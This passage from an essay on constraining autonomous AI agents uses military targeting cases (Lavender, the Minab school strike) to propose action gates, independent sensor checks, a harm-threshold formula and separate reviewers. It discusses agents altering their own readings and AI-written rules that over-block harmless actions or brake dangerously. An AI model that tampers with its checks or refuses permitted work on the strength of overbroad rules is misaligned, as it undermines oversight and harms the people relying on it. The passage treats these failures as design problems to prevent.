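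The directive's definition also leaves a gap. If software picks a building and an officer approves the strike, the system doesn't count as fully autonomous, however little the officer checks. CSIS argues that the definition should cover software that selects targets and directs force, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack.

Reports from Gaza suggest that human approval of AI-selected targets can become cursory. Unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that a program called Lavender scored nearly everyone in the territory on how closely they resembled militants. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their accounts, the program's list of potential targets reached 37,000 people, and intelligence knew that the program was only 90 percent accurate. If that rate held across the list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The officers said they spent seconds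 on each target, mostly confirming that it was a man, which can't show whether he is a civilian. The Conversation quotes one who spent 20 seconds on each and described his role as a "rubber stamp". The Israeli military replied that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful.

Human review also loses much of its value when reviewers rely on old information. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 100 children, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites press reports that a preliminary US investigation found the United States responsible and attributed the strike to outdated targeting data. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers with old data had little reason to doubt the target, according to Semafor's *Humans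 — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that officials bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

A gate could refuse any target that nobody had checked against recent images. An image's date is easy to verify, while it is very hard to establish afterwards whether an officer exercised appropriate judgment. Such a gate would have helped at Minab only if officials couldn't bypass it as they reportedly bypassed the warnings, or if each override needed a named officer's approval. Human approval may also come too late. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing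 told Congress that AI leaves people less time to intervene.

### What can still go wrong

An agent may try everything on the list and still miss an obvious option because, as with detailed legal rules, nobody can foresee every case. In the disk example, nobody listed compressing old files. The rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec had the same weakness: they protected the configuration files named in the examples but not similar ones. Some were also too broad. One banned all pouring, which would prevent a robot from watering a plant.

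The owner can reduce the problem by adding a step in which an engineer or a separate AI model gets a short time to propose something that isn't on the list. If the proposal works, the owner adds it to the list for every copy of the agent.

A gate that relies on wrong facts can be worse than no gate, because people may trust it. A second gauge helps if the two fail independently. If each is wrong 1 percent of the time, both will be wrong in about 1 case in 10,000. But if both read the same faulty counter, the second adds nothing. The owner should also set a maximum age for every reading and withhold any credentials that would let the agent change the readings.

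Delay is a more serious objection, because blocking an action can also cost lives. Suppose p is the probability that a threat is real, H is the harm from failing to act against a real threat, and L is the harm from acting against a false one. In a simple model, acting is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (L + H).

If deleting records needlessly would be nine times as harmful as letting the database stop, the agent should be more than 90 percent sure that deletion is necessary before it deletes them. Being 10 percent sure is enough to justify disconnecting a hospital to stop an attack, if failing to stop the attack would be nine times as harmful as disconnecting the hospital needlessly. Refusing to act is a good default for the database but could be a very harmful one for the hospital. Even stopping can be unsafe, as when one of o1's driving rules made the car brake suddenly whenever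 an obstacle came within five metres.

Owners can set these thresholds in advance, when nobody is under pressure, and let the agent take a limited, reversible step first, such as disconnecting one group of computers. Checking the rules adds almost no delay. Most of the delay comes from waiting for people to respond and for alternatives to work, and the agent can already skip any alternative that would exceed the formula's time limit.

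Records and gauge readings can't settle some questions, such as whether an intruder in a hospital's network intends harm, or whether an engineer who says "do what you have to" has authorized deleting patient files. *Sapien* lets a policy refer such questions to a language model, but that model can be wrong, as Anthropic's classifier was about consent.

The owner can separate these judgments from the rest of the condition and assign them to a person or model other than the agent. That reviewer would have to record an answer before the action, and auditors could have a second reviewer judge a sample of the same cases without seeing the first answer. If the two often disagree, the condition is too vague to rely on for that kind of action. A mistaken judgment about the intruder would still do damage, but it wouldn't excuse the agent from trying the alternatives that the gate can check.
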